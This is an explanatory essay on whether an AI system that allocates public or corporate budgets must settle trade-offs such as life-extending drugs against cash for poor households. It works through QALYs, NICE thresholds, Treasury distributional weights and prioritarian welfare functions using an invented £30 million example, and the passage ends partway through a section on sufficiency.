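# Whether an AI system acting for a government or company must settle trade-offs such as life-extending treatment against poverty relief

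## The choice and a worked case

A distributive trade-off is a choice in which giving money to one group or purpose means withholding it from another. Governments make such choices when they divide public funds between medicine, schools, museums and help for people in poverty. Companies make them too, as when an insurer decides which treatments to cover. Institutions now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help with some of this work. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) lists housing for homeless people, organs for transplantation and food donations among the goods allocated with its help. A system that ranks applicants for a flat must follow some rule, even if nobody wrote it down. People disagree about how complete such a rule has to be and who has the authority to supply it.

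### Why a fixed budget forces a choice

If a health service has a fixed budget and has already made every saving it can by working more efficiently, investing in X means disinvesting in Y, as Baker, Mason and colleagues observe in *Public values and plurality in health priority setting* (2021). A hospital that still wastes money can pay for a new treatment by cutting the waste, and no patient loses care. But such savings run out, and choosing how to spend them also involves a trade-off because they could fund other things. A government can enlarge the budget by taxing or borrowing more, but the cost then falls on present or future taxpayers instead of on another programme.

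The opportunity cost of spending money is the benefit it would have produced in its best alternative use. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which judges whether medicines are worth their price to the National Health Service (NHS) in England, asks its committees to consider this cost because money spent on a treatment they recommend can't pay for other NHS care. A committee knows which disease a new drug treats, but it can't name the patient who will wait longer for a hip operation as a result. It also considers only the care that the NHS forgoes. The same money could have gone to poor families or a library, but ministers ruled that out earlier, when they set the health budget.

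### Budget choices, rule choices and case choices

Ministers who set the health budget make a budget choice, which divides money between purposes. A committee that assesses a drug makes a rule choice, which fixes how to share money within one purpose. A doctor choosing between two patients makes a case choice, which applies that rule to particular people.

The British Spending Review of June 2025 was a very large budget choice. It raised NHS day-to-day spending by an average of 3.0% a year in real terms, to £226 billion by 2028-29 (HM Treasury, 2025). The Resolution Foundation's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) called health the big winner, with a gain out of proportion even to its very large share of the total. Spending reviews tend to draw attention to the winners. The losses are easier to see in John Healey's first Budget as Chancellor, in 2026. He asked every department to cut its capital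 budget by 1% between 2027-28 and 2029-30, according to LBC's *Healey warns of more ‘hard decisions’ and departmental spending cuts*. The cuts should raise about £3 billion towards a £4.7 billion gap in the defence investment plan.

NICE applies a general rule when it decides which medicines to recommend. It measures a medicine's benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health, or a longer period in worse health that counts as equal to it. It then compares the cost of each QALY gained with a threshold. On 5 April 2026 NICE (2026) announced that its standard threshold had risen from between £20,000 and £30,000 per QALY to between £25,000 and £35,000. The government made the change, the first since NICE began work 26 years earlier. NICE agreed that this was the government's role, holding that government should decide the level of health spending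 in a service funded by general taxation. NICE expects the higher threshold to add three to five medicines a year to the roughly 70 it already recommends.

A rule of this kind can reflect aims outside medicine. NICE says the new thresholds support the life sciences sector and the wider economy, and The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* connects the rise with trade negotiations. NICE can also accept higher thresholds, of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, for treatments of ultra-rare diseases, because companies struggle to develop and test drugs for very few people. Setting any of these figures decides which patients will get a drug before anyone knows who they are.

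Other choices between rules involve no price. Following the political theorist Jon Elster, who studied how institutions hand out scarce goods, Das distinguishes rules by what they compare. Homelessness services in most of the United States give priority to the people in greatest need. Some selective schools admit the pupils who will be strongest afterwards, even if the school adds little. Battlefield medics treat the soldiers whom treatment will help most, and pass over those who will recover anyway and those who cannot be saved. If three hospitals with ten beds each followed a different one of these rules, they could admit different patients.

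Case choices apply rules to individual people. In the American system for allocating organs, as Roth described it in *Local Justice* (1993), a review of Elster's book, patients collected points for medical criteria such as tissue type and for time on the waiting list. Roth also reported that, as an unintended effect, doctors had begun to put fetuses on the list so that they would gain waiting time, and the rules had to change in response. Some case choices are made with hardly any rules. In the 1960s a committee in Seattle decided who would receive dialysis, and it relied heavily on its members' ideas of social worth, which favoured people of higher economic status. Das cites the committee as a warning to anyone who wants an AI system to learn its priorities from human judgements.

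Health researchers describe a similar structure with the labels macro, meso and micro. *Rationing is a reality in rural physiotherapy*, a study of how small services decide whom to treat, notes that decisions at the higher levels often constrain the lower ones. Macro, meso and micro match budget, rule and case choices only loosely, because they refer to places in an organisation. A hospital manager deciding whether to open a children's service is making a small budget choice. *What Factors Do Allied Health Take Into Account When Making Resource Allocation Decisions?* gives the example of a clinician with 30 minutes left in a shift who has to choose which patient to see. This is a case choice, and the clinician may have no rule to follow.

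The distinction is useful for AI because a system may be quite acceptable at one level and contentious at another. Calculating a patient's points under a published rule is a different task from choosing the points, and even more different from deciding how much money transplants should get compared with rent support.

### Acting for a government or a company

In economics, the party that hands over a task is the principal and the party that takes it on is the agent. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) applies these terms to AI systems. An agent is useful because it has more time, knowledge or skill than the principal, and it can use these only if it has some discretion. That discretion does damage if the agent pursues something the principal does not want.

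Korinek and Balwit describe three steps that can fail. The principal has to work out what she wants, convey it to the agent, and rely on the agent to turn it into the right actions. With distributive trade-offs, the trouble starts at the first step. A ministry that has never decided how to weigh a year of life against a poor household's income has no goal to convey, and better engineering can't supply one.

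They also ask whose goals count. A system can do exactly what its operator wants while imposing costs on other people, so they distinguish alignment with the operator (direct alignment) from alignment with society at large (social alignment). This gap is familiar with companies, whose owners may profit from a decision that harms outsiders. It is less obvious with governments because a minister is supposed to act for the public, but a department's goals can still differ from the public's.

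The system's power also varies. It may advise, for example by estimating how many patients a drug would help. It may recommend an option for an official to accept or reject. Or it may decide with binding effect, so that the money moves unless somebody intervenes. Only the last is delegation in the strict sense of giving another body or a system the power to decide, usually within set limits and subject to recall.

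In practice, the boundary between recommending and deciding is blurred. An official who signs 200 recommendations a day is unlikely to be weighing each one. *Use of artificial intelligence in the federal hiring process*, from the United States federal personnel office, quotes a relevant test from federal policy, under which a use of AI is "high impact" if the output is a "principal basis" for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effect on, among other things, a person's civil rights. On that wording, a recommendation can qualify even though a human signs the decision. The White House budget office, which issued the policy, requires agencies to apply minimum risk management practices to such uses.

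Advice also involves trade-offs. Eckersley pointed out in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) that a system helping to allocate doctors' time and laboratory tests must, implicitly or explicitly, weigh some people's length and quality of life against other people's.

### Objective functions and social welfare functions

Many AI systems are built around an objective function, a formula whose value the system tries to make as high as possible. The formula can be anything a designer is able to calculate: sales, minutes of viewing, the share of correct predictions. A social welfare function is a more specific thing. It turns the well-being of every person into one score, so that outcomes can be ranked. A common form is a weighted sum,

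W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where u₁ is the well-being of the first person under a given option, w₁ is the weight that the planner attaches to that person, and so on through the population. The option with the highest W comes first. If an authority gives a system this formula to maximise, the social welfare function becomes the system's objective function.

The choice of function can reverse a ranking. Suppose two people's well-being stands at 2 and 8 on some scale. One policy would change these figures to 3 and 8, and another to 2 and 10. If the function adds the figures, the second policy ranks higher, by 12 to 11. If it counts only the worst-off person's well-being, the first ranks higher, by 3 to 2. Both functions use the same facts, and a programmer could not choose between them by gathering more data about the two policies.

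Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) argue in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that setting every weight to 1 is itself a position on how to distribute benefits. They extend the point to systems whose designers never thought about welfare. In their example, a school has money to help some students pass an exit exam, and it trains a model on past records to predict which students the help will work for. A model that maximises correct predictions treats each success as equally valuable, regardless of which students get the help or how much passing would matter to each of them. The school has therefore adopted a rule for distributing benefits without discussing one. This follows from the mathematics of the objective, whatever the school intended.

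Some systems make decisions for which nobody wrote a formula. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, will answer a question about where to spend public money even though its developers never specified a social welfare function for public budgets. Its answer can still favour one group over another.

### The £30 million case

The following case and its figures are invented. An authority can spend £30 million on one of three programmes. It can't split the money or save it for later.

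| Programme | Who benefits | What each receives | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a drug | 500 patients aged about 75 | Two QALYs | £30,000, the median |
| B: cash payments | 10,000 households | £3,000 | £12,000 before the payment, £15,000 after it |
| C: an arts programme | 300,000 users | A benefit worth £120 | £30,000, the median |

Programme A greatly benefits a few people, who are ill and old but not poor. Programme B goes to the households with the lowest incomes and raises those incomes by a quarter for one year. Programme C reaches 30 times as many users as B has households, but each user would lose little without it. A real authority would know less than the table gives, because trials might leave the drug's effect uncertain and ticket prices don't show the value of a concert. The example treats these facts as certain so that any remaining disagreement is about how to compare the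 benefits.

Choosing between A, B and C is a budget choice. Rule choices and case choices would follow it, for example if 800 patients were eligible for a drug but the authority could buy enough for only 500 of them. The opportunity cost of A is already awkward to determine, because it is the benefit of the better of B and C, and deciding which is better means comparing money for poor households with art for people on middle incomes.

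An AI system could take any of the roles above in this case. As an adviser, it might produce the table, which already involves choices about what to count. The table gives one benefit in QALYs and two in pounds, and another analyst might have included the hours that carers save or the number of children in the 10,000 households. As a recommender, the system would have to choose one programme, and with binding authority it would pay out the £30 million.

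The case leaves three questions open. What, if anything, would settle the choice between the programmes? Does a system working for the authority need a settled answer, or could it do its job with some comparisons unsettled? If an answer is needed, who may give it?

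## Measures that put health, income and culture on one scale

The three programmes in the £30 million case produce years of life, household income and evenings at a concert. Economists usually compare such outcomes by converting each into money. Official bodies publish rules for the conversion, and the choices made in those rules can change which programme ranks first.

### Building a QALY

To calculate a QALY, analysts first need a description of the patient's health, which NICE has long obtained through a questionnaire called EQ-5D-3L. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds*, it covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In each area the patient reports no problems, some problems or extreme problems, which score 1, 2 or 3. Someone with some pain and no other problems is in state 11121, one of 243 possible health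 states.

A formula called a value set turns each health state into a single number. Full health scores 1, being dead scores 0, and states that people judge worse than death score below 0. The numbers come from surveys in which the public judges how good or bad different states would be. The British value set dates from the early 1990s.

Analysts then multiply the value by the time spent in that state, so ten years at 0.7 make 7 QALYs. A treatment that raises someone from 0.5 to 0.7 for ten years gains 2 QALYs, as does one that gives a dying patient two more years in full health. Programme A could be either kind of drug. Anyone who thinks that saving a life differs from relieving a chronic illness will not see that difference in the QALY total.

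The choice of value set affects how cost-effective a treatment appears. NICE has proposed a new value set for a questionnaire with five levels of severity in each area instead of three. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* describes a test of the new values on 39 past decisions, with the drugs and their prices unchanged. Cancer medicines became more cost-effective, while medicines for other conditions became less cost-effective if they improved quality of life without extending life.

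### Comparing a drug with a threshold

To judge a new drug, NICE calculates an incremental cost-effectiveness ratio:

(cost of the new treatment − cost of current care) ÷ (QALYs with the new treatment − QALYs with current care)

Programme A costs £30 million more than doing nothing and gains 500 × 2 = 1,000 QALYs, so it costs £30,000 per QALY. That figure was the top of NICE's old range and is the middle of the new one.

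Whether £30,000 per QALY is a good price depends on what else the health service could do with the money. The Pharmaceutical Journal reports University of York estimates that a QALY from existing NHS care costs between £5,000 and £15,000. *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about £13,000. If the £30 million for programme A came out of care that costs £13,000 per QALY, other patients would lose about 2,300 QALYs while the drug's patients gained 1,000.

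HM Treasury uses a much higher figure for the value of a year of health to society. Lord Livermore, then a Treasury minister, gave it as £70,000 per QALY, in 2020–21 prices, in the parliamentary answer *Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025). The Department of Health and Social Care uses the same figure to compare policy options, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025).

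The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. The £70,000 is an estimate of what people are willing to give up in other goods for a QALY, and the £13,000 is an estimate of what it costs the NHS to produce one. Similarly, people may pay £2 for bread that costs 50p to bake. If both estimates are right, a larger health budget would be worth more than it cost, unless the money had equally good uses elsewhere.

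### Putting a price on a small risk

A new crash barrier or a limit on air pollution slightly lowers the risk of death for many people, and nobody can say whose life it will save. Economists ask what those people would pay for the reduction. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay £20 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay £2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is then £2 million. (The numbers are invented.)

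British officials call this the value of a prevented fatality. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government's guidance on assessing spending proposals, stresses that this measure values a small change in risk, not a life. The Treasury doesn't intend it for emergencies or rescues, where the person in danger is identifiable. For policies that change life expectancy, officials use the value of a statistical life year.

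Economists can find out what people would pay by watching what they do or by asking them. For a museum with free entry, they can add up the time and money visitors spend getting there. For a park, they can see how much more people pay for houses near it. Programme C's £120 per user could come from either kind of study. HM Treasury prefers evidence from behaviour because survey answers are often biased or inconsistent, but its own value for a QALY comes from surveys. So although the health figure in the £30 million case looks more scientific than the arts figure, it may be no more reliable.

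For years, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses that its rules would prevent. It has stopped doing so for fine particles and ozone, according to GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026). When the agency proposed tighter limits for new power plant turbines in 2024, it estimated the health benefits at up to $670 million, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. It gave no such estimate for the final rule.

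The EPA's reason, quoted in Newsday, was that exact figures without ranges made the public think the agency understood the effects better than it did. That concern is reasonable, but publishing a range would have addressed it. If the benefit is left out, the costs to industry are still counted, but with less to weigh against them. HM Treasury warns in its guidance that an appraisal that puts no value on safety in effect values it at zero.

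### How distributional weights work

So far a pound has counted as a pound, whoever receives it. A distributional weight changes that:

weight = (median income ÷ own income)^η

The exponent η (eta) is the elasticity of the marginal utility of income, which measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. If η is 0, everyone's weight is 1. If η is 1, the weight is 2 for someone on half the median income and 0.5 for someone on twice the median. If η is 1.3, those weights become about 2.5 and 0.4.

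HM Treasury currently sets η at 1.3, based on a review of international evidence. Officials first adjust incomes for the size and make-up of households, because £20,000 goes further for one person than for a family of four. They must then show the weighted result beside the unweighted one. The weights reflect only how much good the money does its recipient, not whether a benefit to a poor person also has greater moral importance.

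American federal agencies briefly had a similar option. On 9 November 2023 the White House budget office issued a new version of Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing regulations. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) explains that this version added weights based on the marginal utility of income. The new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024, but the budget office withdrew it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. An American analyst and a British one could therefore rank the same policy options differently, even with the same data.

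### The £30 million case in pounds

Suppose that the authority values a QALY at £70,000 and uses no weights. Programme A is worth 500 × 2 × £70,000 = £70 million. Programme C is worth 300,000 × £120 = £36 million, and programme B is worth 10,000 × £3,000 = £30 million. Cash comes last because each pound paid out counts as exactly one pound of benefit. (These sums leave out discounting, the practice of counting later benefits for less than earlier ones.)

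Weights leave A and C where they are, because their users have the median income of £30,000 and so a weight of 1. They raise B. A household on £12,000 starts with a weight of 2.5^η, which falls to 2^η as the payment takes its income to £15,000. The payment is so large that the analyst has to add up the value of each successive pound:

value per household = ∫ (30,000 ÷ y)^η dy, for income y from 12,000 to 15,000

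At η = 1 the integral is 30,000 × ln(15,000 ÷ 12,000), or about £6,690. For any other η it is

30,000^η × (15,000^(1−η) − 12,000^(1−η)) ÷ (1 − η),

which at η = 1.3 comes to about £8,520. Multiplying by 10,000 households gives the totals in the table.

| Assumption | A: drug | B: cash payments | C: arts programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | £70m | £30m | £36m |
| η = 1 | £70m | £67m | £36m |
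| η = 1.3 | £70m | £85m | £36m |

B overtakes A at an η of about 1.06, when a £3,000 payment is worth £7,000 to a household. HM Treasury calls such a figure a switching value. At η = 1, the household's first extra pound is worth 2.5 times as much as a pound to someone on the median income. At the switching value, it is worth about 2.6 times as much. The choice between the drug and the cash therefore depends on a difference too small for anyone to measure.

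HM Treasury's guidance contains values on both sides of the switch point. It uses 1.3 for distributional weights, but *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes 1.0 for the same elasticity. In discounting, this elasticity measures how much less an extra pound will be worth to people in future if they are richer than people today. The discounting guidance lists 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 as plausible estimates. The technical annexes to HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026) re-examine the elasticity, so the 1.0 may change.

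The result also depends on how the weight is applied. The official formula multiplies the whole change in a group's income by one weight. If that weight is based on the households' starting income, the formula values B at £75 million with η = 1, which already puts the cash ahead of the drug, and at £99 million with η = 1.3. Using one weight would cause little error for a payment of £50, but it overstates the benefit of this larger payment because the household is less poor by the time it receives the last pound.

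The value placed on a QALY could also change the order. At £35,000, the top of NICE's new range, A would be worth £35 million, and without weights the arts programme would come first. The £70,000 figure is in 2020–21 prices. If the authority raised it by 22% for inflation, A would be worth £85 million, matching B even at η = 1.3.

An AI system with one of these formulas as its objective function would move the whole £30 million from patients to poor households if somebody changed a single setting from 1.0 to 1.3. It could then report the value of its new preferred option to the nearest pound. A more useful system would report the setting at which the preferred option changes, so that the authority could see what its decision depended on.

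HM Treasury tells officials to use such totals only to compare different ways of meeting the same objective. Even then, the totals give only an initial ranking. Decision makers must then consider who gains and who loses, the risks, and any benefits that have no price. A, B and C have different objectives, so British officials could calculate the table above but should not rely on it to choose between them.

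### How NICE's threshold changed

NICE chose its range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY by deliberation in its early years, when it had no good evidence on what NHS care cost per QALY. Drug companies later considered the range badly out of date. In *Why the government must urgently raise the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold*, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) calculated that inflation had cut the range's real value by 47% since 1999, and that the upper figure would have been £56,794 if it had kept pace with prices. The ABPI asked for £40,000 to £50,000, arguing that the low threshold discouraged investment and pointing out that the Treasury valued a QALY at £70,000. It accepted that the NHS would need extra money for this.

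Vallejo-Torres and colleagues reject the comparison with prices. They think the threshold should be an estimate of how much health the NHS gives up when it spends money on a new drug, and that general inflation is a poor guide to this. They add that the original range was never based on such an estimate, so updating it would preserve the mistake. This seems right for a committee that spends a fixed health budget. The ABPI's comparison with £70,000 is a better argument for giving the NHS more money than for spending its current budget on more expensive drugs.

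The change came through trade policy. On 1 December 2025 the government announced an agreement under which British medicines would enter the United States without tariffs. The Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, reports in *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold* that the tariff promise lasts at least three years and that Britain agreed to raise its spending on medicines from 0.3% to 0.6% of GDP. A week later ministers proposed to give themselves the power to tell NICE which threshold to use. The higher range took effect in April 2026. Zubir Ahmed, a junior health minister, told Parliament in *Medical Treatments* (2026) that the new range was in line with the trade deal's commitments. NICE's *Rationale for implementation approach* described the change as "not a typical methods change".

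NICE already recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates, so the three to five more it expects to add each year are a small increase. The cost is much less clear. Official forecasts allow for £3.3 billion more a year on branded medicines by 2028/29, but that covers more than the threshold change. Wes Streeting, then health secretary, thought the cost would be nearer £1 billion. Karl Claxton, a health economist at York, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that the threshold change alone would eventually cost about £5 billion.

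Vallejo-Torres and colleagues object that nobody assessed how much health other patients would lose or how prices would be affected. A higher threshold, they point out, lets companies charge more for drugs they would have sold for less. They cite an estimate that spending an extra £1 billion a year on new medicines would lead to about 4,500 more deaths and the loss of nearly 120,000 QALYs a year.

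That estimate implies that existing care produces a QALY for about £8,300. At the £13,000 per QALY they cite elsewhere, the loss would be nearer 77,000 QALYs. But £1 billion spent on drugs at £30,000 per QALY would gain only about 33,000, and less if some of the money went on higher prices for drugs the NHS would have bought anyway. The loss therefore exceeds the gain on any of York's figures, though its exact size is uncertain.

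Streeting replied that the government would not cut services to pay for the drugs, and his department said the money would come from the increase it had already received in the 2025 spending review. This does not answer the objection. Ed Wilson, a health economist at Exeter, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that new money could also be spent on other things, and that reducing waiting lists would probably produce more health per pound.

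The government's stronger argument is that the threshold now serves aims other than health, such as keeping drug companies in Britain. OHE thinks elected ministers should arguably set the threshold, since voters care about innovation and growth as well as health. It also asks whether any evidence supported the figures chosen. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues consider the promised economic benefits largely unsubstantiated. They also ask why analysts should measure a drug's effects carefully if they then compare the result with a number from a trade negotiation.

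Ministers could have left the threshold alone and listed the economic benefits separately, beside the lost health. The health department did something like this for a related measure, a cut in the rebates that some drug companies pay to the NHS. In its *2026 Statutory Scheme for Branded Medicines* (2026), it converted the lost income into QALYs and multiplied them by what society would pay for each. If existing care costs £15,000 per QALY, a figure the department has used before, and society values a QALY at £70,000, every pound the NHS loses counts as a loss of £4.67. The department still preferred the change, partly because the American deal required it, but readers can judge that decision against its estimate of the net cost to society, £32.5 million over three years.

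### Disability and ability to pay

Some critics argue that QALYs discriminate against disabled people. Suppose a drug gives two patients ten more years of life each. One will be in full health, and the other has a permanent disability, unrelated to the illness, that sets the value of each year at 0.6. The drug gains 10 QALYs for the first patient and 6 for the second, although both would die without it. In the £30 million case, if programme A gave its patients two extra years but a disability reduced the value of each year to 0.8, the drug would be worth £56 million instead of £70 million and would fall below the cash payments at η = 1.

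Defenders reply that NICE assesses a drug for everyone with a condition and doesn't choose between individual patients. They also point out that QALYs favour disabled people when a treatment improves the disability itself, because those people have more health to gain. Both replies are correct, but neither covers a group in which nearly everyone has a lasting disability and needs a drug to stay alive. NICE can accept higher prices for drugs that treat the most severe diseases or reduce health inequalities, which reduces the effect for some groups. Another remedy is to count every added year of life as a full year, whatever the patient's health. The two patients would then count equally, but a drug that added a year of life in severe pain would score as highly as one that added a year in good health.

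A related worry is whose opinions set the values. Most survey respondents do not have the conditions they are judging, and they may imagine life in a wheelchair to be worse than wheelchair users find it. One reply is that the public pays for the NHS, so its judgement should count. Another is that people adapt to illness, so relying on patients' ratings could make cures look less valuable. The second reply is uncomfortable because it treats disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as a kind of error.

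The other main objection is that willingness to pay depends on ability to pay. Rich people can pay more for the same reduction in risk, so if each income group had its own value, protecting a wealthy suburb would count for more than protecting a poor estate. HM Treasury avoids this by using population averages for lives and QALYs, so a rich patient's year counts the same as a poor patient's. But averages can overstate what a safety measure is worth to poor households. A family on £12,000 a year might prefer £100 in cash to a safety measure for which the average household would pay £100.

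Averages also don't help with goods that people value differently, such as concerts. If programme C's users had incomes of £60,000, their larger budgets might explain why they valued it at £120 each. A weight with η = 1 would halve the programme's total to £18 million. An authority can therefore use distributional weights to answer the objection about ability to pay, but only if it is willing to choose η and defend its choice.

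## How much priority the worst-off should have

Distributional weights do not settle whether the same amount of good should count for more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Suppose a single painkiller could spare either of two people an hour of equal pain, and one of them has had a much harder life. Someone who only wants to do the most good has no reason to prefer her, but many people think her harder life is a reason to give it to her.

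Philosophers discuss how much priority the worst-off should have by using a scale of well-being on which each step is an equal benefit, whoever receives it. Parfit insists on that assumption in *Equality or Priority?* (1995), because without it nobody could ask whether the same benefit matters more when a worse-off person gets it. He also warns that numbers on such a scale look more precise than the facts behind them. Some economists refuse to compare different people's well-being. Adler replies in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy* (2024) that such comparisons are common sense, and shows that the usual social welfare functions give arbitrary rankings without them.

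The £30 million case therefore needs new figures, which are again invented. One unit of well-being here means a year in full health on the median income.

| Programme | People | Lifetime well-being without it | Gain for each | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a drug | 500 | 70 | 2 | 1,000 |
| B: cash payments | 10,000 | 45 | 0.07 | 700 |
| C: an arts programme | 300,000 | 70 | 0.0017 | about 510 |

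Lifetime well-being covers a person's whole life, including future years. A gain of 0.07 is about 25 days of a good year. To keep the sums simple, the whole gain goes to one person in each household. At £70,000 a unit, Programme C's £120 per user is worth about 15 hours.

### Adding up well-being

Utilitarians choose the option with the highest total:

W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ,

where w₁ is the first person's lifetime well-being, and so on. On this rule the drug comes first, by 1,000 units to 700. The rule is attractive because nobody's gain counts for less than anybody else's.

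The usual criticism of utilitarianism is that it ignores who gains. If a policy took one unit of well-being from someone at 45 and gave it to someone at 70, the total would stay the same, and a utilitarian would have no objection. Economists express the opposing view as the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, provided that the transfer narrows the gap between them, loses nothing and affects nobody else.

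### Giving extra weight to the worse off

The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined a parent with one healthy child and one who has a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. Nagel still thought it more urgent to help the disabled child, though other considerations might outweigh that urgency.

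Parfit noticed that two beliefs could explain Nagel's judgement. One is that inequality between the children is bad in itself. The other, which Parfit named the Priority View, is that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. He compared being badly off to being high on a mountain, where people would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, on the Priority View, a benefit to a badly off person matters more because her life is going badly, whether or not anyone else's is going well.

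The difference matters when inequality falls and nobody gains. If the authority cancelled programme A and then lost the money, the patients would end up closer to the level of the poor households. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to call that an improvement in one respect. Some philosophers accept this, including Larry Temkin, who thinks a world where everyone is blind is in one way better than a world where only some people are, although he doesn't think anyone should be blinded. Parfit thought this "levelling down" objection had great force but wasn't decisive. People who hold the Priority View avoid it.

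To turn the view into a formula, economists transform each person's well-being before adding it up:

W = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ),

where g rises more and more slowly as well-being increases. A standard choice, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, is

g(w) = w^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ),

with the logarithm of w when γ is 1. The parameter γ (gamma) sets the degree of priority. A small gain to someone at level w then counts in proportion to w^(−γ). If γ is 0, everyone's gains count equally and the formula gives the utilitarian total. If γ is 1, a gain counts twice as much for someone with half the lifetime well-being, and if γ is 2, four times as much.

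In the £30 million case, programme A scores 1,000 × 70^(−γ) and programme B scores 700 × 45^(−γ). B comes out ahead when

(70 ÷ 45)^γ > 1,000 ÷ 700,

which happens once γ passes about 0.81. (That sum gives the patients the weight for their starting level. They become slightly better off as they gain, so the full formula puts the switch at about 0.78.) Programme C trails A at every value of γ, because its users are as well off as the patients and gain less in total.

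Few officials have an opinion about whether γ should be 0.7 or 0.9. Adler explains the parameter through leaky transfers, which are easier to picture. Suppose a policy takes one unit from a person at 70 and passes only part of it to a person at 45. With γ at 1, the policy is an improvement if at least 64% of the unit arrives. With γ at 2, 41% is enough. At the value of γ where B overtakes A, the figure is 70%, so an official who would accept a loss of more than 30% should choose the cash.

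### Why γ differs from η

The η in the official distributional weights enters its formula in the same way as γ, but η describes how the benefit of extra money falls as people get richer, and economists can look for evidence of this in how people behave. γ expresses how much more a given improvement ought to count when it goes to someone badly off. Parfit wrote that just as resources have diminishing marginal utility, utility has "diminishing marginal moral importance".

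An analyst who accepts both ideas multiplies the two weights. With η at 1, a poor household's first extra pound does 2.5 times as much good as a pound at the median income. With γ at 1, each unit of that good counts 1.56 times as much for a person at 45 as for a person at 70. A pound for a poor 45-year-old therefore counts nearly four times as much as a pound for a 70-year-old on the median income.

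Some people are badly off in ways that money does little to relieve, and the same sum might do more good for somebody healthier and happier. A utilitarian would then give the money to the better-off person. Someone who holds the Priority View might not, because a smaller benefit could matter more when it goes to someone worse off.

Confusing η with γ can change the decision. The 0.07 in the table already allows for a pound going further in a poor household, because at £70,000 a unit it values a £3,000 payment at £4,900. That corresponds to an η of about 0.6. At the Treasury's 1.3, each household would gain about 0.12 units, and B would beat A by roughly 1,220 to 1,000 even without priority for the worst-off. An official who raised η out of sympathy for the poor would be presenting an ethical judgement as a finding about the value of money. If a colleague then added γ for the same reason,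 that sympathy would count twice.

Choosing γ, unlike choosing η, also requires deciding where to set zero well-being. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, point out that the Atkinson formula needs a ratio scale, a scale with a meaningful zero. Zero income is easy to identify, but zero lifetime well-being is much less clear. Suppose the authority moved the zero point so that everyone's figure fell by 30. The patients would stand at 40 and the poor at 15, with the same gains as before, and B would overtake A at a γ of only 0.36. The public could therefore learn very little from a published γ without the zero point.

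### Priority when outcomes are uncertain

Real policies are gambles, which causes trouble for the Priority View. In a version of one of Adler's examples, a policy will put either Lillian or Maya at 70 and the other at 30, with equal chances, so each can expect 50 on average. Another policy would give each of them 49 for certain. Both women have better prospects with the gamble, but with γ at 0.5 the formula ranks 49 each above 70 and 30, whichever woman gets the 70.

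Anyone who uses the formula must therefore either reject a policy that improves everyone's prospects or choose one that is certain to produce what they consider a worse outcome. Utilitarians avoid the problem because they compare totals, and 70 plus 30 is 100 while 49 plus 49 is 98. Adler would reject the gamble because at least one of the two women would oppose it if both knew how it would turn out. In *The Priority View*, McCarthy defends the principle behind the view but argues that the view itself fails.

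Adler's answer seems reasonable for a government, which is still responsible for the people a risky policy leaves worse off. But it means a ministry could reject a policy that every citizen would have been wise to vote for before the results were known.

### Putting the worst-off first without limit

As γ rises, the formula approaches a rule called maximin, which counts only the worst-off person:

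W = the lowest of w₁, w₂, …, wₙ.

If nobody in the authority's area were worse off than the 10,000 poor people, maximin would choose the cash payments, even if each payment were £3 and the drug gave each patient 20 years. But if one person were worse off than them, at 20, and none of the three programmes affected her, maximin would rank the programmes equally. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst-off person under each option, and then the next, until the options differ. It would choose the cash in both situations.

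Adler objects that leximin approves any transfer to a worse-off person, however much of it is lost along the way, as long as the giver ends up better off than the receiver was at the start. Hardly anyone would support such a transfer if 99.9% of it were lost.

Maximin is often associated with John Rawls, whose difference principle requires a society to make its worst-off group as well off as possible. Rawls didn't intend the principle as a rule for individual spending decisions. Parfit explains in an appendix on Rawls that it applies only to the basic structure of society and only together with principles of equal liberty and equal opportunity, and that it concerns a representative member of the worst-off group rather than individuals. Rawls also treated public goods separately. A follower of Rawls could use the difference principle to criticise a country's tax and benefit system without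 having a fixed view on how to spend the £30 million.

Parfit found an ambiguity in Rawls that bears on budgets. Sometimes a benefit can go only to better-off people, and withholding it would help no one else. An arts grant that the authority must either spend on the arts or return might be an example. Rawls seems to give three different answers about whether the resulting inequality is worse, neutral or better. Parfit concluded that Rawls's main arguments support allowing the benefit.

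### Making sure that everyone has enough

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters morally is that each person should have enough. He thought equality and rankings of rich and poor were distractions. In his view, a person with less than a millionaire has no complaint if she has what she needs.

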